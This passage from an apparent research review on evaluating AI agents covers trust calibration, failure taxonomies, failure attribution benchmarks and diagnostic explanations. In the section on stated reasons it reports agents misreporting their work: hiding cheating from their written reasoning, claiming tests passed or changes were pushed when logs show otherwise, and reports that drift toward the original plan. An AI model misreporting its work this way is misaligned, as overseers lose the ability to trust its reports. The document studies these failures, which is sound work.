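Each of these experiments took place in a single session, and most used tasks that had no consequences for the participants. The wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI. They also found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

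Logs from deployed agents cover longer periods, but they record only behaviour. For example, the growing use of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users shows that they rely on the agent more, but not whether they trust it more or whether their reliance is appropriate. To find out, an operator would have to audit a sample of cases each month, calculate over-reliance and under-reliance, and give the same users a short trust questionnaire. If trust rose while the agent's success rate stayed the same, users would probably be checking less without good reason. If distrust stayed high after the operator fixed a fault, the operator might need to show users that the agent had changed.

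### Whether trust calibration is the right goal

Measures of appropriate reliance need a right answer to compare people's decisions with. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions don't have one. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, and it is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

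This was appropriate reliance by the usual measures, because the tool was right and the hiker followed it. But they don't measure whether the hiker should have dealt with the uncertainty another way, such as waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking someone with more experience.

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration works only for what decision theory calls "small-world" problems, where the options and their possible consequences are known. In "large-world" problems, some of them are unknown or can't be known. They say calibration assumes that someone can judge whether the AI's output was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the goals are already settled. An AI may change what its user wants during the conversation, and then the standard changes too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises a related difficulty for personal and moral advice,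 where there may be no single correct answer.

They also accuse researchers of turning large-world problems into small ones to measure them. The trip to Japan in *Plan-Then-Execute* seems a fair example. People planning a holiday usually change their minds about where to go and what to spend, but participants received a fixed list of sights and a maximum hotel price. The researchers then compared the result with a reference sequence of actions.

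Defenders of calibration can reply that companies give agents many small-world tasks. A refund policy settles most refund claims, and a flight is either booked for the right date or not. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so their objection does not apply to measuring over-reliance on these tasks. Even open-ended tasks have parts that someone can check. A holiday plan has no single correct answer, but a user can still check whether the hotel exists and what it costs. A user who accepts an invented hotel has relied on the agent too much.

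A defender could also point out that a question we can't answer for a single case may be answerable across many. We can't know whether the other path would have spared this hiker, but accident records might show which path is safer in a storm. This reply works for decisions that many people face in similar conditions, and fails for new or unusual ones.

Another possible defence is to make the theory more precise, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* does. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework assumes the person's goals are already known, an assumption they dispute. That is a good answer when the goals are completely open, but when only a few are plausible, an evaluator can repeat the calculation for each. If the left path is better for a hiker who wants speed and worse for one who wants shelter, the tool should have asked the hiker which mattered more.

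Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by whether it reflected the person's goals and whether the person used a suitable strategy, but they don't offer a measure to replace calibration. They admit that judging decisions this way is hard, partly because people find it absurd to call a decision good when it led to a bad outcome such as a head injury. Their criticism therefore mainly limits where a team should use reliance rates. The shop can report over-reliance for refund claims. If it also used an agent to plan its product range, it would do better to record which alternatives the staff considered, whether their goals changed during planning, and whether they still agreed with the decision some months later.

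## Sorting and locating failures

Developers can't tell what to change from success rates, catch rates and over-reliance alone, because these metrics only count failures. The 160 wrong refunds in the shop's audit could come from an outdated policy document, a faulty search tool or poor arithmetic, and each would need a different fix. To find the causes, the team has to read traces, sort the failures into recurring kinds, called failure modes, and find the step where each run went wrong.

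### Reading traces and writing categories

The team starts with two samples, say 100 runs that failed and 100 that apparently succeeded. Some of the apparent successes will turn out to be failures that the check missed. The rest show how often the agent does something questionable without causing harm.

Failed runs need to be compared with successful ones because a behaviour can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. In the work that introduced MAST, a list of failure modes for systems of several cooperating agents, verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites this finding and adds an example from a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the attacks that worked, but they also delivered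 the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The first figure may therefore reflect only how the benchmark's designers chose the tasks, rather than a weakness in how agents handle such responses.

For each run, the reader writes a plain sentence about the first thing that went wrong, such as "used last year's returns policy". After a few dozen runs, the team groups the notes into categories and writes a definition for each, with one example that belongs and one that doesn't. A useful category identifies something a developer could change, which "bad reasoning" doesn't do because it fits almost any failure.

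Sometimes a trace doesn't show why an agent failed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A refund trace might show that the agent opened the returns policy but not which version it received. The team would have to start logging the version before it could tell whether the policy was outdated or the agent misread it.

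### Testing agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people should label the same runs independently, because a category that only its author can apply is no use for counting. Suppose they label 100 wrong refunds as either a policy error or something else:

| | Second coder: policy error | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: policy error | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First coder: other | 10 | 20 | 30 |
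| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs, but some of that agreement is luck. Each coder chose "policy error" 70% of the time, so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of runs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

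The chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders should discuss the 20 disagreements, rewrite the definitions and test them on new runs, because relabelling the old runs would mostly test whether the coders remember the discussion.

*Verifying the Verifiers* reports higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.929 between people who attributed failures on a software-engineering benchmark. The best LLM judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to blame defects in the task for the agent's failures, which would lead developers to fix the task instead of the agent. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two annotators can share a misunderstanding.

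### Counting, weighting and fixing

Suppose the shop sorts all 160 wrong refunds. The costs and repair times below are invented, but the average cost matches the $10 used earlier for correcting a wrong refund.

| Failure mode | Runs | Cost per run | Total cost | Days to fix | Saving per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an outdated returns policy | 80 | $4 | $320 | 4 | $80 |
| Refunded the wrong item | 50 | $8 | $400 | 10 | $40 |
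| Paid the refund twice | 20 | $30 | $600 | 2 | $300 |
| Paid another customer | 10 | $28 | $280 | 4 | $70 |

The outdated policy causes half of the failures, but double payments cost almost twice as much in total and take half as long to fix. Based on these figures, the team should start with double payments. It might still put payments to the wrong customer first, because the cost of recovering the money doesn't include the harm from any breach of privacy. A team without cost figures can weight failures with severity scores like those in the Princeton study.

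Rare failure modes may not appear in the sample. If none of 100 randomly chosen runs contains a certain failure, its true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). For serious failures, the team should also search the full logs for warning signs.

After a fix, the team recounts failures on new runs using the same definitions. The success rate often rises by less than expected from the table, because some runs contain more than one error. If 20 of the 80 refunds under the outdated policy were also for the wrong item, correcting the policy would fix only 60. A fix can also cause a new kind of failure. For instance, a rule that blocks double payments might stop a customer from returning two identical items.

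### Published lists of failure modes

A team can take some of its categories from published lists. MAST groups 14 failure modes under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Its creators derived the modes from 150 traces, and the dataset covers more than 1,600. TRAIL, a 2025 set of traces, divides errors into reasoning, planning and execution. *DoVer* (2025) notes that even strong models with long context windows struggled to debug TRAIL's traces.

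Two newer lists sort failures differently. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use ten modes:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context, missing context, overlooked context, instructions not followed |
| Control flow | Stopping too early, failing to stop, repeating steps |
| Action | Action that contradicts the reasoning, wrongly called tool, error while a tool runs |

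*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, has 18 modes. According to *ReCast* (2026), they cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination.

A fixed list helps a team notice failures it wasn't looking for and compare its agent with others. But the categories have to fit many systems, so they are often too broad to guide a repair. An outdated returns policy and another customer's order history would both fall under "wrong context" in the list of ten, although the first is a problem with documents and the second with account access. The list also has no category for a correct run that was marked as failed because the answer key was wrong. MAST's modes for misalignment between agents don't apply to a shop with only one agent. MAST also labels whole runs, so it shows what kind of failure happened but not where in the run it happened.

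It therefore makes sense for a team to write its own categories first and then go through a published list for anything it missed.

### Silent failures

Traditional programs often stop with an error message where something breaks. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can instead fail silently, continuing to a wrong or unsafe result after an early bad decision. The models that searched a catalogue for "Vortex Labs" instead of "VortexLabs" failed this way, because the search returned no results and raised no error.

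A monitoring system that counts error messages will miss such runs. It will also count many harmless errors, since an agent may get a timeout, try again and succeed. Teams can catch some silent failures with rules about results, such as an alert when the agent treats an empty search result as proof that something doesn't exist. They can find the others only by checking the final outcome or reading runs that apparently succeeded.

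### The decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a run to fail. Most studies look for the decisive step, which is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Earlier steps stay the same, while later ones can change in response to the correction.

Suppose the shop's agent finds the right order, opens last year's returns policy, calculates that the customer is within the old 60-day limit, and issues a refund that the current policy forbids. Issuing the refund did the harm, but opening the wrong policy was the decisive step, because the later steps were reasonable given that policy.

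The step that causes a run to fail is often harder to notice than its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong, and a reviewer looking for the worst step would probably choose one of them instead of the wrong click.

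Finding the faulty steps in a failed run by hand is slow. Experts hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) each needed about 31 minutes per run, and the runs averaged 33 steps.

### Four ways to find it

The simplest way to locate a failure is to have an LLM judge read the trace, either all at once or one step at a time. The judge's instructions matter; *CoLFA* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to distinguish the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on, and to ignore errors the agent later corrected.

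Another method traces dependencies between steps. The system in *FALAT* (2026), by Rafi, Kim and colleagues, first writes down how the task should go, without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't shape the expectation. It then summarises the trace and lists suspicious steps. For each pair of suspicious steps, it decides whether the later one builds on the earlier one, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new error. It discards errors that the agent corrected or never used. It then judges whether fixing each remaining step would have rescued the run, and compares the best candidate with its neighbours. In the refund example, the link from the refund back to the policy would point to the right step. A language model makes all these judgements, without rerunning the agent to test them.

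A constraint checker tests each step against rules. AgentScope, Bi and colleagues' system, has a rule for each of its ten failure modes. One rule checks whether a tool call matches the purpose the agent had just stated. AgentScope collects the violations and picks the one that best explains the failure. Checking one 120-step trace takes up to 242 model calls and 750 seconds. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also classes AgentRx, another diagnostic system from 2026, as a constraint checker.

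The remaining method is replay, in which the team restores the agent and its databases to the moment before a suspect step, changes only that step and lets the agent continue. *DoVer* uses replay to test each attribution as a hypothesis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a causal claim requires such an intervention, or an estimator validated against interventions, because someone reading a finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it.

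To replay a run in which the agent has already paid a refund, the team must restore the database as well as correct the conversation, or the money will still be missing. Even then, the restored copy may behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one and ran a fixed sequence of actions. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random-number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have exposed the fault, because they all agreed.

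The experiment doesn't show how much such differences would distort a real diagnosis, because it used no language model and the final grade was the same in every case. A team can check for them by also replaying the run unchanged and comparing that replay with the original.

### Accuracy on natural failures

The usual test for locating failures is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the decisive step. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of the runs, each at most ten steps long, and hand-built teams produced the other 58, which are longer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even advanced reasoning models found the decisive step less than 15% of the time when the benchmark came out.

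Results from 2026 are much higher. The table gives the share of runs in which each method chose exactly the labelled step. It includes a test of plain judges from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Published | Short runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, best results | June | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| AgentScope, best results | September | 38.1% | 25.9% |
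| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | October | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Plain judges (Zheng and colleagues) | October | 42.9–52.4% | 25.0–39.3% |

Of the five recent models used as plain judges, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer ones. The plain judges roughly match the specialised methods, which ran on older or smaller models. Better models may therefore have achieved much of what those methods were designed to do.

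These figures don't establish a clear winner. The percentages reported by Zheng and colleagues imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 longer runs, so the best scores have margins of error of about 12 and 18 points. FALAT's two best results also come from different models. Its procedure does seem to help, since removing the layered summary of the trace lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on short runs from 42.0% to 31.7%.

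Near misses are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. FALAT came within five steps of the labeled step in up to 53% of the longer runs, but two steps chosen at random from a 29-step run (the average length) would be that close about a third of the time.

### Why injected errors are easier

Researchers build some benchmarks by inserting errors into agent runs. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run, injects one error, and keeps the run only if it then fails. *AgenTracer* also uses injected faults and replay to label its data. With this method the cause of the failure is known, but injected errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves.

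Bi and colleagues built a set of 303 failed runs, mostly by injecting errors. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the step with the error in 28% to 31% of them, compared with 2% to 4% for a judge that read the whole trace at once. This gap overstates AgentScope's advantage because the researchers chose the errors from the same ten failure modes that AgentScope checks for, and because a judge that went step by step did better than the whole-trace judge with some models. The step-by-step judge reached 18% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 33% to 35% for AgentScope. On the natural failures in Who&When, the two were about equal with GPT-5.1.

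Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the one with the greatest effect on the outcome.

Duan and colleagues, in results published in November 2026, found a larger gap between injected and natural failures. Their system, RecordRoute, learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text mark a faulty step. It found 90.9% of the injected errors in *Who&When Pro* and 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, a set of natural failures.

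RecordRoute also did badly on injected errors from agent frameworks it hadn't trained on, with an accuracy of 49.0%. Always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%. On familiar frameworks, it reached 86.8% even after the researchers removed the task and masked the content words in the traces. It had probably learned the typical form of an injected error, which a shop's real failures may not share.

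These tools are better at producing a shortlist than at picking the single right step. On Who&When's short runs, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the labelled step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the top three in a random order. A developer could start with those three steps, although these figures don't measure whether such help leads people to the right diagnosis.

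Current models may also contain more information about failures than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of small models as they processed traces. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right 11% to 14% of the time. The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which companies using a commercial model usually lack.

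### When several errors interact

The search for a decisive step assumes that one exists. Suppose the current returns policy allows 30 days, the old one allowed 60, and the agent makes two mistakes. It opens the old policy, and it misreads the purchase date as 30 days later than it was. Whether either mistake is decisive depends on when the customer bought the item:

| Days since purchase | Old policy only | Misread date only | Both mistakes | Correcting one mistake |
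|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Wrong refund | Wrong refund | Wrong refund | Never enough |
| 80 | Correct refusal | Correct refusal | Wrong refund | Enough, whichever it is |

At 50 days, no step is decisive, because correcting one mistake would still leave the other to cause a wrong refund. At 80 days, correcting either mistake would be enough, and the usual definition selects the earlier one, even if the later one is easier to prevent.

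Rafi and colleagues allow for the first case by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. In that case, the set contains both mistakes. In practice, they look for a single step, and they acknowledge that their method may be less precise when errors are spread over many steps. Yeh and colleagues count any erroneous step that contributed to the failure and that the agent didn't later correct, even if correcting that step alone wouldn't have been enough. This definition suits compound errors better, but annotators need more judgement to decide whether a step contributed.

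People also disagree about what the agent should have done. For example, one person might expect it to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The three experts in the study by In and colleagues independently examined 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one.

This is good evidence that a single label hides real disagreement, but it doesn't show that decisive steps are rare. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may come from some experts being stricter than others. When annotators had to name one decisive step for TraceElephant, their agreement was considerably better than chance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent.

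In and colleagues also argue that models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. They ran each model three times on every failed run and ranked the steps by how many of the three answers attributed the failure to them. They compared this ranking with one based on the experts' votes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on longer ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models have some ability, but on longer runs they were still far from matching the experts.

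A team can use replays to measure how much each error contributed to a failure without having to choose a single cause. Suppose the agent succeeds in 2 of 20 unchanged replays and in 12 of 20 when it receives the current policy. The correction raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25. The team can then correct the date alone, and then both mistakes together. If only the joint correction works reliably, the team should record both failure modes for that run but count its cost once.

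## Whether explanations help people diagnose failures

A replay can confirm what caused a failure, but developers have to suspect a step before they can replay it. Few want to read dozens of tool calls to find a suspect step, so they often start with something shorter, such as the agent's own account of its work or another model's summary. Such an explanation saves time if it leads them to the right cause, but if it is wrong and convincing, they may fix the wrong thing.

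### Four kinds of explanation

Take the refund that the shop's agent wrongly granted after opening last year's returns policy. A developer could learn about the mistake from any of these:

| Explanation | Example | What it can reveal | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The tool call that opened the old policy | What the agent did, and in what order | It is the record itself, but lacks anything nobody logged |
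| Agent's stated reasoning | "The customer is within the return period" | What the agent claimed to be considering | The facts, yes; whether they drove the decision, only by experiment |
| Summary built from the trace | "The agent used an outdated policy at step 4" | Which steps probably mattered | Yes, if each statement points to a step |
| Report on many traces | "80 of 160 wrong refunds used the outdated policy" | How common a problem is | Yes, by recounting the traces |

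The trace a product displays often mixes recorded actions with the agent's descriptions of them. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, a participant read that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two. The result a tool returned is better evidence than the agent's description of it.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

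An agent's stated reasoning is faithful if the reasons given are the ones that caused its behaviour. It can be factually correct and still unfaithful. Suppose an agent refuses a refund and writes that the customer bought the item 40 days ago, while the policy allows 30. Both facts are correct, but the agent might have refused because the customer was rude. A developer can test this by replaying the decision several times with the purchase date changed to 10 days ago and everything else unchanged. If the agent still refuses, the purchase date did not cause the refusal.

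In recent tests by AISI, models that cheated often left the cheating out of what they wrote, which is evidence of unfaithful reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites two papers from 2023 in which a model's stated reasoning differed from the process that produced its answer, but both concern much older models. None of this evidence shows how often current agents give false reasons in ordinary work.

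Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied the easier question of whether an agent's account matches the log. They compared agents' final messages with the recorded tool calls in the Stanford dataset of coding sessions. Across 5,115 sessions, the final message referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A short message has to leave things out, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. But messages were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in those where the developer didn't, so developers can't tell from a message's completeness whether the code will need changes.

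Unsupported claims are a bigger problem than omissions. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files, and another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository when the log contained no such command. In a hand check of 99 claims, the log supported only 36. The sample deliberately included claims from every category of an LLM judge's verdicts, so 36% doesn't estimate how often agents' reports are accurate. The judge accepted 66 of the 99, which suggests that a team should test a model before relying on it to verify an agent's report.

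Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also argue that agents' reports drift back towards the original plan when the agent has departed from it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as "read" and "write", and calculated

repair index = share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

The index rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. This is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because part of the correlation follows from the formula. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index can't be above zero.

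### Summaries that point to the trace

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for explaining agents to end users. It splits the user's goal into requirements. For a refund, one requirement might be that the customer bought the item within 30 days. At each step, a language model assesses whether the agent is behaving as if the requirement is settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it, and must cite the relevant place in the trace. Fixed rules then discard assessments without a valid citation and label any mismatch between the agent's behavior and the evidence. If the agent issues the refund without looking up the purchase date, the label is "ungrounded". If it has found the date but keeps asking the customer for it, the label is "missed external evidence". Another model call rewrites this structured report in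 plain language, without adding anything from outside it.

To test the framework, a human annotator built the same kind of report by hand for 32 traces of question-answering agents. The framework reproduced 82% of the entries on average, compared with 6% for a model that filled in the whole form at once. An entry counted as wrong if any detail in it was wrong. When a model wrote summaries directly from the traces, the annotator judged about half of them unfaithful to the trace, but judged none of the framework's summaries unfaithful. Every method used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger model might write better summaries directly from the trace.

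An LLM judge overrated the direct summaries, giving 83% of them a positive overall rating, while the annotator gave one to only 22%. Vineis and colleagues did not test whether their explanations help anyone find the cause of a failure.

Another approach is to show users the evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. Across 96 tasks, it reduced 497 visited pages to 227, and reviewers judged 84% of the highlighted passages valid. Some of the others did not appear on the page, because the model had treated its own reasoning as page content. The tool also missed about 14% of the relevant pages. Users can spot an invented passage by checking the page, but they can't easily tell when a page is missing.

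### What an explanation should improve

An explanation is useful for diagnosis if it improves at least one of these results without making the others worse:

- the time people take to reach a correct diagnosis;
- the share of failures for which they identify the correct cause;
- the agent's success rate on new tasks after they have repaired it;
- the share of wrong outputs they accept, measured together with the share of right outputs they reject.

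The comparison group should have the raw trace and the same amount of time. To score the diagnoses, the team needs failures whose causes it has established by replay or by inserting an error. Ratings of clarity or confidence can't replace these scores, because people can find a wrong explanation clear.

### Explaining a single run

Laying out a trace more clearly may help people diagnose failures even without an added explanation. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's trace as an interactive tree and marks errors in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it went wrong and why. They got 95% right with the tree and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. The questions were easier than real debugging because each covered only part of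 a session and listed possible answers.

In one user's own project, the tree marked three errors in red, but the user had to work out what they meant. One was a temporary limit on web searches that did no harm, and the other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files. The user learned about the missing tool from the agent's closing summary, not from the red marks.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports larger gains from a system that adds a diagnosis. The system classifies the failure, draws a diagram of the run, explains the cause and recommends a fix. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each examined one failure with the raw trace, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with Joshi's system.

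| | Raw trace | General model's explanation | Joshi's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: accuracy on the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Technical: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Technical: quality of proposed fix, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Non-technical: accuracy on the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: quality of proposed fix, out of 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

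The scores presumably include partial credit, because with ten technical users and one failure each, the share who found the cause would be a multiple of 10%, not 89%.

The failures were also few and unusual. All 32 came from a GPT-4 agent working on short programming exercises, sometimes limited to one or two iterations. In 18 of them, the agent ran out of iterations, which is easier to diagnose than most faults in a deployed agent. The counts are also inconsistent, since Joshi's table of failure types lists one planning failure, but the discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%, which would be 14 of the 32.

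The averages also don't show what happened when the system was wrong. Its classifier put 26 of the 32 failures in the right category, so it would mislead people in some cases. Suppose developers find the cause of 50% of failures unaided, and an explanation tool names the right cause 80% of the time. With the tool, they find 90% of the causes it gets right but only 15% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to

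0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 15% = 75%

but on the failures the tool misdiagnoses, it falls from 50% to 15%. If those are the rare and expensive failures, the shop could lose more than it gains. A test should therefore include some wrong explanations and report their results separately.

There is less evidence about systems with several agents. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners and built XAgen, a tool that combines a flowchart of the agents' work with an LLM judge and a place for users' feedback. Eight of their colleagues used it to improve two deliberately flawed workflows, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They rated XAgen higher than raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool, particularly for its flowchart, but the researchers did not measure time or accuracy. One participant called the judge's feedback "sometimes even more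 thorough than my own", and some copied its comments straight into the agents' instructions, which could be efficient or careless depending on how often the judge was right.

### Finding patterns across many runs

A developer who reads a few traces can guess at a pattern but can't tell how common it is. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that proposes patterns and measures their frequency in separate steps. "Scouts", which are language models with access to the traces, read a sample and propose hypotheses. "Investigators" each take one hypothesis and test it on every trace. They extract the relevant feature with a language model, count it with code and compare groups such as successful and failed runs. The report includes only confirmed findings, each with its frequency, supporting traces and a suggested fix.

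For the shop, a scout might notice that the agent used an outdated policy in a few wrong refunds. An investigator would then check which policy the agent opened for each of the 1,000 requests, including those it handled correctly.

In the main test, 12 professional engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six got one from Claude Code with subagents, the strongest alternative. The engineers didn't know which system had produced their report. Manglik and colleagues then ran the modified agents on new tasks. They repeated the experiment with 16 engineers and APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks.

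| Tasks | Unmodified agent | After the alternative's report | After Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| APEX-Agents | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On spreadsheets, performance rose by 30.4 points with Insights Generator and by 16.2 with the alternative, a difference of 14.2 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 25). For a study of 12 people, this is strong evidence, because it measures repairs on new tasks instead of opinions about the report. But all six engineers in each group had the same report, so the result compares one report with another and doesn't show how much the quality of each system's reports varies.

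The 30.4 points also don't measure the value of having a report, because no group of engineers worked without one. In a separate automated test, a coding agent repeatedly modified a spreadsheet agent that started at 41% to 44%. The spreadsheet agent reached 78% when the coding agent saw no report or traces, and 84% when it had reports from Insights Generator. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting a capable model edit the agent. Human engineers might also have found many of the fixes without a report.

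The results on APEX-Agents were much weaker. The gain over the unmodified agent was about one and a half tasks out of 144, and the difference between the two reports could be due to chance. In the automated test on these tasks, Insights Generator had a clear lead only when spending was unlimited, and each round of analysis then cost about $174.

Twelve experts scored the individual findings in the two systems' reports almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, so their ratings would not have predicted the gap on spreadsheets. A team choosing between diagnostic tools should measure the repairs that result from each.

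### More confidence without better judgement

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work and found that the design emphasising the process helped people least in spotting wrong answers. Their 12 participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price.

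The final interface, mentioned earlier under human review, combined the checklist with the full trace. Its 12 testers judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The checklist may have contributed to this higher confidence because it followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick. A tick would be more useful if it came from an independent check of the result.

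Displays of uncertainty can increase the overconfidence they are meant to prevent. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a shade of red behind each word.

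| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Colouring individual words increased agreement with the model, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked on a source in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

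The displays might have worked better with more accurate confidence scores. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers deliberately kept its scores, which were often overconfident, to reflect ordinary practice. Even with accurate scores, a team should record whether people still open the evidence.

Warning people about a system's limitations has little reliable effect either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues gave each of 418 people in the United Kingdom one of five introductions to an AI tool that assesses photographs of skin lesions. One showed that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the tool's prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions, each with a reliability score and a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced it.

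The warning had small and inconsistent effects on participants' trust in individual predictions, and no effect on their answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for prior differences between participants. The set of 15 cases participants saw affected their trust more than the introduction they read. Their trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. Developers repairing an agent can get this kind of feedback by running it again to see whether their diagnosis was correct.

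## Tracking an agent over time and comparing versions

If developers rerun a repaired agent on the same tasks and it scores clearly better, they can be fairly sure the repair is the reason. Scores from live use are harder to compare because other things also change from month to month. A new reviewer may be stricter, new users may phrase their requests differently, the requests may get harder, or the company that supplies the model may change it without notice.

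### Harder requests and unannounced model changes

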